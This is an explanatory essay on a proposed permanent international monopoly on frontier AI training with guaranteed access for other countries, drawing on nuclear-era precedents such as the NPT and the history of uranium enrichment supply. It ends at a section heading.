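# A permanent monopoly on frontier AI development with guaranteed access for every country

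## The bargain and the terms needed to follow it

A permanent monopoly on frontier AI development is one proposed end state for the international governance of AI. A single international body, the consortium, would hold the exclusive and permanent right to train the most capable AI systems. Under the access bargain, every other country would promise not to build such systems, and in return the consortium would promise to supply it with the use of its models, computing power, or a share of its earnings. No such treaty exists, and it is an open question for which countries, if any, this supply could replace the right to build.

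### An offer to a middle-sized country

Suppose the consortium makes its offer to the United Kingdom. Britain fits the definition of an "AI middle power" in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) because it hosts no frontier developer, but its market and regulators give it some influence over how companies deploy their models. DeepMind began in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Britain's flagship public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws roughly 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what AI sovereignty can mean for countries outside the United States and China.

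*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty whose terms can be used here. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought would make Britain a founder of the project, so the terms applied to Britain here are the ones it drafts for countries outside. Britain promises not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) unless the consortium agrees. A limit of this kind on a training run is called a compute threshold. As long as Britain verifiably keeps the promise and does not attack members, it is in good standing and receives a share of the profits, the right to buy access to whichever models the consortium opens to outsiders, the right to trade in AI products, and a pledge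 that nobody will use the AI against its sovereignty. Forethought meant these terms to be interim, with new ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045; without that clause, Britain would be giving up frontier training permanently.

Britain could break the deal by training a large model in secret. It would need a data centre first, and the fastest construction of a frontier site so far took around four months (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), by a developer that already had the chips and engineers. The consortium could break the deal much faster by switching off the service, and perhaps so could the government of any country that hosts its data centres. In June 2026 an American export-control order led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models within days for everyone, including British users. A country that never signed could also build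 its own frontier system, and Britain would then be keeping a promise that no longer provided the intended safety.

The supplier can break the bargain in days, and the recipient needs many months at least to do anything about it. Two kinds of preparation would narrow that gap. Latent capacity is the stock of skills, chips and facilities that would let Britain start frontier development if the bargain failed. Supply guarantees are the legal, physical or financial arrangements that maintain access when the supplier would rather end it.

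### Training, running and adapting a model

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, which are set through training. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model gets something wrong. The first stage of training uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues, and estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion.

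All that spending produces a file that the developer can copy for almost nothing, as can anyone else who obtains it. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. This causes most of the difficulty in designing an access bargain.

Running a model also takes computing power, though much less than training one. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least sixty-four linked chips to run Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. A national service would need many such groups of chips, but still far fewer chips than a training cluster. Models also perform better with more computing power. Many of the recent gains have come from letting models work longer on each question, so a country with a tenth of another's chips would get weaker performance from the same weights. So while the treaty restricts computing power for training, the consortium may have to supply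 it for running models.

Adapting a model, or fine-tuning it, means training a finished model a little further on a smaller body of material, such as radiological images or text in a national language. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national-language model made this way in the single-digit millions of dollars. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. It cannot advance the frontier, since the stronger model must already exist. But it requires only that model's answers, so others can copy some of its capability even when the supplier keeps the weights private.

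A supplier can give others the use of a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers, and users reach it through a website or an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The supplier can filter requests, change the price, or end the service. With an open-weight release, users download the weights, and the supplier cannot get them back.

### From a share of the profits to the right to train

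Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use "benefit sharing" for efforts to speed up other countries' access to what AI produces, whether by sharing development resources, access to systems, or money. For a country weighing an offer it is more useful to ask how much it could do without the supplier's further consent. From least to most autonomy:

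1. A share of the profits. Money is flexible, and a government can spend it on hospitals as easily as on AI. If it does want frontier AI, though, there is one seller, and the seller sets the price.
2. Hosted access. The country gets the use of the model, possibly the best one in existence, for as long as the supplier keeps serving it.
3. A model on domestic machines. Nobody abroad can switch it off. The country needs its own data centres, at a cost Woodward and Rogoyski put between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services, and it still depends on the consortium for the next version.
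4. The right to adapt that model. The country can fit it to its own languages, laws and industries. It can also strip out the safeguards.
5. The right to train a new model. Only here does the country decide for itself what to build and when.

Even the last of these falls short of independence, since the United States and China both rely on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

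A development monopoly by definition removes the top of this range, the right to train new frontier models. A consortium worried about misuse will also want to withhold model weights, because it can't recall them once it has shared them and their safeguards are fairly easy to remove. Under Forethought's draft, countries outside the project can count on profits and hosted access, but releasing weights requires a two-thirds vote. A recipient country therefore has the most to gain from negotiating for domestic copies and the right to adapt them.

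The monopoly would stop frontier development by the companies that release open-weight models, which a British negotiator might cite as domestic copies that are already free. These models now trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. After signature, the best downloadable model would be whatever already existed or could be trained below the threshold, unless the consortium chose to release something better, so the lag could grow to years.

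### Three claims about substitution

The claim that access can replace building may mean that access gives a country the same economic benefit, the same security, or the same say over the technology as building it would. People often treat these as one claim, but the evidence for each differs considerably.

The economic claim is the strongest. Most of AI's economic value lies in running models, according to analysts whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite, although most announced investment goes into training. Dennis and colleagues likewise think that almost nobody needs to develop a system from scratch to benefit from one. The builder keeps the profits, however, so the package should include a profit share.

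Price is the larger worry. In early 2025, a month of moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, but they note that further falls may depend on the market staying competitive, and a monopoly would end that competition. So the economic claim seems right, provided the consortium opens its good models to outsiders and doesn't charge monopoly prices.

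The claim is much weaker for security. If a country runs its cyber defence on models hosted by someone else, the host can disable that defence. Keeping an older model at home helps, since sorting logs or reviewing code does not require a frontier model, but Woodward and Rogoyski regard this fallback as a minimum and no substitute for parity with attackers.

They also point to satellite navigation. The American GPS signal was free to the world, but Washington could deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Free access had met these governments' economic needs but not their security needs, and the access bargain would forbid countries from responding the same way by building their own frontier AI. However, a monopoly that works would also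 keep frontier AI from a hostile neighbour. A country with dangerous neighbours might therefore come out safer overall if it has good relations with the consortium's leading members, but not if it fears them.

Another question is how much say a country has over the technology. Dennis and colleagues speak of technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technologies according to its own values and interests. Hosted access gives very little of it, because the supplier decides what the model refuses to do, which languages it handles well and which abilities come next. The right to adapt the model gives some back. A vote inside the consortium would give a country a different kind of say, over what everyone gets, but everyone else's votes would dilute it. It is hard to see how access alone, in any quantity, could give a country self-determination.

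All three claims compare having access to frontier AI with building it, but most countries cannot build it. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to developing frontier AI independently. A small country with no AI industry would sign away a right it could hardly use, so guaranteed access of any kind may be an improvement. France and Canada are in a different position because their companies Mistral and Cohere already train and release general-purpose models, though below the frontier.

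### Why a monopoly, and why for good

The usual argument for a monopoly starts from the race among developers. Finke describes companies that want, or say they want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because a rival would overtake them. A developer without rivals could stop when something looked wrong. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

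The other argument is that every additional frontier developer creates another target for weight theft and another site where a dangerous system could escape control. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, add that inspecting finished systems is too late because dangerous abilities may appear during training. They propose one highly secure facility, a ban on advanced development everywhere else, and shared benefits for the signatories.

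This case is contested, including by people close to it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* ends with the tentative guess that merging the Western developers would be bad because it would concentrate power. A global monopoly goes much further than that merger. The paper also lists reduced access to advanced AI for the rest of the world as one consequence of a single project, so the bargain has to restore by treaty the access that centralisation tends to take away.

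"Permanent" means that the treaty sets no date or condition for restoring the right to build. Most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end. Finke recommends five years, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favours explicitly interim arrangements. One argument for permanence is that a known expiry date lets developers prepare for that day and gives lobbyists a decision to influence.

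Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally needs every party's consent to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A permanent treaty can still include such a clause. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew in 2002 under a clause on extraordinary events.

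Because the monopoly would be permanent, Britain would also be giving up something it can barely do now but might later find easy. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that algorithmic progress alone halves the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that pace held for ten years, which is far from certain, fifteen halvings would reduce the computation for a model that takes 10^27 operations today to about 3 × 10^22, a run that a university could afford. Hausenloy and colleagues already expect the threshold to come down over time for this reason.

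The most similar existing bargain is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has about 190 members. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, the recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and Article IV affirmed every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. A country could therefore give up nuclear weapons and still build reactors, but a single frontier AI training run may produce useful and dangerous capabilities together.

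## What the nuclear treaties offered in place of a right to build

There are three nuclear precedents, and they differ in how much a country may still build for itself. Under the American plans of 1946, an international authority would have owned the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and nations would have kept the rest. Article IV of the NPT leaves nearly all of the civilian industry with nations. Article V covers peaceful nuclear explosions, where the civilian device is also a weapon, and offers the explosion as a service. Article V is much less well known than Article IV, but it is closer to what an AI monopoly would offer.

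### An authority that would own the dangerous activities

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. Most steps towards a reactor are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a legal plant would have to work out what its operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want a policing job.

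The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous steps away from nations altogether. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run the plants that turned it into bomb material, and hold the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever the uranium was for, so finding the mine would be warning enough. A compute threshold works the same way. An inspector who finds an unauthorised training run of 10^27 operations can identify a violation without knowing what the model was for.

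The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it would solve one of a bomb-maker's three problems: obtaining uranium or thorium, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from the result. (Uranium-235 is the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share.) Mining, enrichment, plutonium production and explosives research therefore went to the Authority. Nations could keep radioactive tracers for medicine and industry, small research reactors and power reactors, though the consultants were less sure about power reactors.

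The power reactors depended on denaturing, in which the Authority would mix the fissile material with another isotope so that it could still run a reactor but would not readily explode. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out. Undoing the mixing would take a fairly large plant and a good deal of engineering skill. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They estimated that the Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power as a by-product, leaving the rest to national and private competition.

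Denaturing was the plan's weak point. Within weeks General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, called its leading scientists together to assess how much safety it gave, according to the Department of State press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The idea has worked for uranium, since most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, which is useless for a bomb without further enrichment. But it has not worked for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The consultants had at least expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to change. They wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it, and to stay ahead of everyone else in research so that it could.

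The Acheson-Lilienthal report also proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, because the Authority could not defend a plant against the country hosting it. If one government seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory, other countries would still have similar ones. An AI consortium could spread its data centres in the same way, which might also give the host countries some protection against being cut off.

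### Why the plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and its licences but made punishment central. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only once the control system was working.

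Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. In a telegram, the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), described the proposal as a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Each side wanted the other to give something up first. Baruch's stages would have opened Soviet territory to foreign geologists and inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. The United States would have had to destroy those bombs under Gromyko's treaty, with no working system to check what the Soviet Union was building.

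Better terms might not have helped. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, were not convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union could also build its own bomb. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up with America and Britain within three or four years. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on the American approach at the end of 1946, blocked it in the Security Council, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

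The talks broke down between the United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest countries, so nobody found out whether leased fuel and a licence would have satisfied Sweden or Brazil. Their failure is therefore mostly evidence about whether rivals would accept an AI bargain. China now holds roughly the position in AI that the Soviet Union held then.

After this failure the United States moved to almost the opposite policy. In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but became mainly an inspector, and the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training directly to other governments. The recipients promised to use this help peacefully but did not have to give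 up any technology. Atoms for Peace therefore spread the ability to build along with the benefits. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a Canadian-supplied reactor with American heavy water. By the mid-1960s both superpowers wanted a treaty that required a stronger promise in return for supply.

### Article IV: the right to keep building

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together and took it through a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva. Their first drafts, in 1965, offered almost nothing on peaceful energy, as Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet diplomat at the talks, recalls in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. Countries without nuclear weapons had to bargain for Article IV. The phrases below show what they got, and come from the official text on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) site, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear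 Weapons (NPT)*.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty begins, "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of the parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The parties were agreeing that every country already had this right and that the treaty left it alone, rather than granting it. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian delegate, reports that Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told his parliament in 1967 that the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on this principle.

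The right covers "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". For AI the important word is "production", because it allows a country to build the technology as well as buy it. Under a development monopoly, a similar clause would keep "use", exclude "production" above the compute threshold and probably restrict some "research" too.

Article IV places two conditions on this right. The first is that countries hold it "without discrimination". Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality", but Canada's delegate called the addition redundant. The second is that countries must exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II". Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Brazil tried twice, without success, to add a right to civilian nuclear explosives to Article IV.

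The second paragraph is about supply. All parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". The draft of August 1967 had mentioned only a right to take part in exchanging information. Nigeria asked for a duty as well, arguing that a right to take part means little if nobody has to deal with you. Italy, which had little coal or oil, asked for equipment and materials to be included. Shaker notes that it had not forgotten how hard it was to get German coal during the war. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, argued that countries giving up their own experiments should in fairness receive the benefits of other countries' experiments. Timerbaev reports that Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the ransom for these countries' signatures was getting somewhat out of control.

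The final sentence adds that parties "in a position to do so" shall help develop peaceful applications, especially in countries without nuclear weapons, and with consideration for poorer regions. It is doubtful that all this obliges anyone to deliver much. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) traces Articles IV and V to people who believed that even a small arsenal could deter an attacker, and who wanted the nuclear powers to share peaceful technology without reservation. Seaborg read the words much more narrowly, telling the Senate that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might be a factor. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed a firmer commitment, under which the nuclear powers would regularly transfer set amounts of fissile material, but the Geneva committee never seriously examined it.

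Countries could accept the vague promise of supply in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the article's first paragraph let them build civilian nuclear technology that nobody would sell them. An access bargain for frontier AI would remove that fallback, so its supply clause would have to be much more exact.

### Does the right include enrichment?

Article IV's closest parallel to the AI problem is enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far the operators enrich the uranium. The treaty does not mention enrichment, and governments still disagree about whether the right covers it.

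Iran and many non-aligned countries hold that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment. They can point to the word "production" in Article IV, and to Article III, which lets suppliers export equipment for "the processing, use or production of special fissionable material", a term that includes enriched uranium, if inspectors can follow the material. When the UN General Assembly commended the treaty in 1968, it stated that signatories would be able to acquire equipment for producing nuclear material. Shaker explains this passage as a concession to Italy and others. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that year that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under inspection. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all enriched uranium while belonging to the treaty as states without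 nuclear weapons.

American governments have argued more recently that Article IV contains no right to enrich. Lawyers who take this position can read "production of nuclear energy" as generating power, question whether a plant with no plausible civilian customer has a peaceful purpose, and argue that a country that deceives inspectors loses the protection of Article IV. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set limits, including a fifteen-year cap on enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but left open whether Article IV includes a right to enrich. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

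Part of the trouble is that "a right to enrich" can mean either that the NPT does not forbid enrichment under inspection or that suppliers must hand over enrichment technology on request. The first claim seems strong, given Foster's testimony and decades of practice. The United Arab Emirates also gave up enrichment in a separate agreement with the United States in 2009, which would hardly have been necessary if the NPT already ruled it out. The second claim is weak, since "fullest possible" leaves so much to the suppliers' discretion.

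An AI treaty could produce the same argument. If it protected "peaceful uses of AI" without defining them, governments would soon disagree about whether they included fine-tuning a supplied model, distilling it, or training a new one just below the threshold.

### Article V: the explosion without the device

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, release natural gas from rock and hollow out underground storage (the American programme was called Plowshare). A nuclear explosive was small enough to lower down a borehole and cheap for its power. In 1964 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that it would charge about $350,000 for a blast equal to 10,000 tons of TNT and $600,000 for one 200 times larger.

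However, an explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. The drafters could not find a harmless version to leave in national hands, as they could with reactors, so Article II covers every nuclear explosive device and Article V offers the benefits instead. The main terms came from principles that the United States put forward in March 1967, and Mexico then turned them into an article:

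- The nuclear power brings the device, keeps it under its own control and sets it off. The customer never holds it.
- The service is open to all parties without nuclear weapons "on a non-discriminatory basis".
- The charge for the device is "as low as possible" and excludes research and development.
- Countries can obtain the service through an international body in which those without nuclear weapons have "adequate representation", or directly from a nuclear power.

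This is very close to hosted access. The customer describes a job, and the supplier does it with a machine that the customer is not allowed to own, without sharing the knowledge behind it. It is the only nuclear model in which countries give up a civilian product completely and receive its output instead.

The pricing rule would matter even more for AI, because training a leading model is very expensive while answering one more question costs very little. If a treaty excluded research and development from the price, recipient countries would pay roughly the running cost and the consortium's members would pay for the training. Recipients would still need to check what the price leaves out. The American prices covered the explosive and its firing, but Shaker lists safety studies, site preparation, transport and emplacement as extra.

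India and Brazil rejected the arrangement and insisted on a right to build peaceful explosives. Other countries worried about losing "spin-off", the knowledge that weapons research generates for civilian industry, and Switzerland wanted a binding commitment to share it. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the industrial spin-off "infinitesimal", and Sweden's delegate said that his country's reactor research had not suffered from the lack of a weapons programme. They may well have been right about reactors, but the same argument is harder to make for frontier AI, because training one model teaches a developer much of what it needs to build the next.

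No country ever officially asked for a peaceful nuclear explosion, according to Timerbaev, although the IAEA had prepared to provide the service with technical panels, observation rules in 1972 and a dedicated unit in 1974. He attributes this to the danger of radioactive contamination and the lack of a convincing practical need. The United States carried out its last peaceful test in 1973, having found conventional methods preferable on economic, environmental and political grounds. The Soviet Union continued until 1988 and set off 124 peaceful explosions in all, some to put out burning gas wells. It gave up a plan to use explosions to divert northern rivers because the fallout would have crossed its borders and violated the 1963 test-ban treaty.

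India, which had never joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Allowing peaceful explosions also left an obvious loophole in any limit on weapons tests. The superpowers agreed on a cap for weapons tests in 1974 and needed another treaty, in 1976, to limit the size of peaceful explosions. Neither treaty came into force until 1990, according to a United Nations background paper. In the 1990s the negotiators of a complete test ban considered an exception for civilian explosions and decided against it. UNIDIR's history of those talks, *Unfinished Business*, has a chapter on the question. The 1996 treaty, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), commits each party not to carry out a weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion". It is still not in force, but in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article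 V in the light of it.

Article V shows that most governments will give up a device with both military and peaceful uses in return for a promise of its peaceful benefits. But the device turned out to be nearly worthless for peaceful purposes, nobody used the promised service, and India, which valued the device, stayed out of the treaty. Article V is therefore weak evidence that countries would accept the same terms for frontier AI, which they want very much.

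Countries gave up explosive devices on the day they joined, while negotiations on the service were to begin "as soon as possible" after the treaty entered into force. The special agreement meant to set out the details never appeared. This did little harm because there was no demand for the service. In an AI treaty, the same gap could leave recipient countries with neither the right to build nor a working supply, so the supply agreement should be ready for signature with the main treaty.

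### The three models beside an AI monopoly

| Model | What nations give up | What they receive | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of 1946 | Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production, explosives research | Leased fuel, technical advice, power from the Authority's plants | Tracers, research reactors and some power reactors, under licence |
| NPT Article IV | Nuclear explosives only (through Article II) | A loose promise of equipment, materials and information | Build a civilian nuclear industry under inspection; enrichment disputed |
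| NPT Article V | All nuclear explosives, including civilian ones | Explosions as a service, at low charge | Choose whether and where to use the service |
| AI development monopoly | Training above the compute threshold | Hosted access, computing power, profits or model weights, as agreed | Use AI, and train below the threshold |

The AI bargain combines the exclusive authority proposed in 1946 with the compensation offered in Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither has a record of working, because the 1946 authority was never created and no one ever used the Article V service. The part of the nuclear regime that let countries go on building civilian nuclear technology has worked, at least in keeping nearly every country inside the treaty.

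### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

The largest difference from the nuclear case is that the civilian product and the dangerous one may be the same AI model. A reactor and a bomb share much of their supply chain, but they are different machines that need different grades of uranium, and inspectors can measure the grade. The same model weights that help a laboratory design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Training a model to refuse such requests is the closest equivalent to denaturing, but anyone with the weights can undo it far more easily. The consortium therefore has reason to prefer hosted access, the arrangement closest to Article V, even for ordinary civilian uses.

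Accounting is also harder for AI, because stealing ten kilograms of fissile material leaves a gap in the books, while copying model weights leaves the original in place. The consortium could count chips, which are physical and concentrated in fewer hands than uranium. But the chips that train a model above the threshold can also run an ordinary commercial service, and better algorithms keep reducing the number that a given model requires. AI has no fixed requirement comparable to the one on which Barnard and colleagues could base their plan, which was that no atomic explosive was possible without uranium. They saw no sign that this would change.

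Supplying AI also differs from supplying nuclear power. A reactor can run for decades on the same design, and its owner mainly needs fuel, whereas an AI model may fall behind within months. A recipient country therefore needs new versions as well as continued service, and it can't stockpile versions that don't exist yet.

Finally, nuclear technology has substitutes. Countries that went without peaceful nuclear explosions used ordinary explosives and diggers, and a country without reactors can burn gas or build wind farms. If frontier AI becomes as useful as its developers expect, the substitute would be an older or smaller model, and under a monopoly no other supplier could offer a better one.

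## What happened when countries relied on guaranteed nuclear fuel

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and more than half of the countries with reactors do not enrich any themselves. They pay foreign plants to do it, and depend on them for as long as their reactors run, which may be forty years or more. This is the longest record of governments relying on a promise of supply for a technology they could in principle have built. Suppliers broke or rewrote the promise several times in the 1970s and 1980s. Reactors still seldom ran short of fuel, mainly because their owners could buy it elsewhere.

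### The United States closes its order books

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the terms in *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors* (1975). The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the three American plants, offered fuel for the economic life of a reactor at essentially the price Americans paid. In its agreements with other governments, it promised equitable access, which American officials had explained as first come, first served.

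From 1973, customers had to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery, and those needing fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to do so. At the end of May, the Commission's Brussels office expected Western European orders for only seven reactors. By the deadline it had received 33 requests. GAO could not fully explain the rush, but the oil crisis had sped up Europe's nuclear plans, and there were doubts that Europe's own enrichment plants would open on time. Signed and pending orders now covered reactors with a total capacity of 364,000 megawatts, more than the 320,000 that the Commission's three plants could supply.

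The Commission stopped signing contracts that summer. It made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had already promised them fuel. It then departed from first come, first served, which would have given Japan 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of 33. Officials took six contracts from Japan and gave five of them to European customers. All 15 American applicants got firm contracts. The last 45 foreign applicants got conditional ones, which would take effect only if regulators approved the reuse of plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers anyway, but the Commission took no further long-term orders.

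Much of the shortage existed only in contracts. Five years after the government stopped taking new orders, Voigt, the Energy Department official in charge of uranium, explained why to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear exports. In the NRC's *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), he agreed that customers could clearly never have taken the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. In 1975 the government even let them postpone or cancel their orders without charge. But the law forbade it to sell more than its plants could produce, and it did not want to build another. Since 1971, according to a government paper in the Ford Library, it had held that private industry should provide the next plants. Congress rejected the bill meant to bring this about, and the government took no new orders for about five years.

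By the time they reopened, customers could also buy enrichment from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, or Eurodif, a French-led consortium. In the year to mid-1979, the owners of six German reactors and one Spanish reactor ended American contracts worth about $1 billion, although Voigt put the American price roughly a quarter below the European one. He accepted that German utilities were under some pressure to buy from Urenco, but they had also told him they feared being unable to get their fuel out of the United States.

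Both European ventures began before the closure, so it helped them but didn't create them. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law journal article, similarly concludes that foreign competition was perhaps inevitable over the whole period, but that American policy hastened it. The United States lost customers because it had treated them badly. An AI consortium with a legal monopoly could stop taking new orders without losing any customers to competitors.

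### New conditions on existing promises

Canada stopped uranium deliveries to customers that had signed contracts. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, Canada tightened its terms for everyone. It wanted a veto over re-export, enrichment above 20 per cent, and reprocessing, which means extracting the plutonium from spent fuel. Its existing agreements with the European Community and Japan did not give it all of these powers, so on 1 January 1977 it halted shipments to both while they renegotiated.

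Neither Japan nor the Community had broken any promise to Canada. Shipments resumed in early 1978, after Japan had agreed to new terms and the Community had accepted most of them, with an interim compromise on reprocessing. The embargo caused little physical disruption because utilities held stocks and uranium takes a year or more to go through conversion, enrichment and fabrication before it reaches a reactor. Buyers also took more interest in mines in Australia and Africa.

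India's own case lasted much longer. In 1963 the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium needed for thirty years by two reactors that General Electric built at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India agreed to use only American fuel there. But in March 1978 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act banned such exports to any country, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that did not open all its nuclear sites to international inspection. The ban took effect after a grace period of about two years. India had accepted inspectors at Tarapur but refused to open all its other sites to them.

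President Carter tried to keep the supply going in 1980 by overruling the NRC, which had unanimously refused two shipments, and the Senate let them go by two votes. Two years later the governments agreed that France would take over as supplier under the 1963 agreement. France delivered fuel until the agreement expired in 1993, and India then bought it from China and Russia.

The 1978 act affected even close allies. Voigt told the NRC that some fuel for the European Community had waited three to four months because the Community had not yet agreed to open the negotiations that the act required. In both cases the supplier changed the conditions for good standing after the customer had built its reactors. An American president who wanted to keep his country's promise to India barely overcame opposition from his own regulators and legislature. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if the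 legislature of a country hosting the consortium's data centres could still restrict exports.

### Iran's share in a French plant

In 1975 Iran tried to secure its fuel by acquiring an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, which was building an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards the project and was to receive a tenth of the output.

The 1979 revolution came just as the plant was starting up. Iran's new government stopped its payments and cancelled most of the Shah's reactors, which left it with no use for the fuel. The two sides went to court over the loan and the cancelled orders. When Iran later revived its nuclear programme and asked for its share of the uranium, France refused. Under a settlement at the end of 1991, France repaid the loan with interest and Iran remained a shareholder, but Iran never received any enriched uranium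 from Tricastin.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Iran withdrew first and Eurodif had a real claim for damages. It is better evidence that part ownership does not guarantee supply, since Iran's tenth of the shares gave it no way to get uranium out of a plant on French soil once the French government objected. American planners had considered a similar offer in the 1970s, for an enrichment plant that was never built. According to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, a private group led by the engineering firm Bechtel was negotiating with foreign investors, including Japanese ones, over shares in the plant without access to the classified technology.

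### Two reserves that nobody has used

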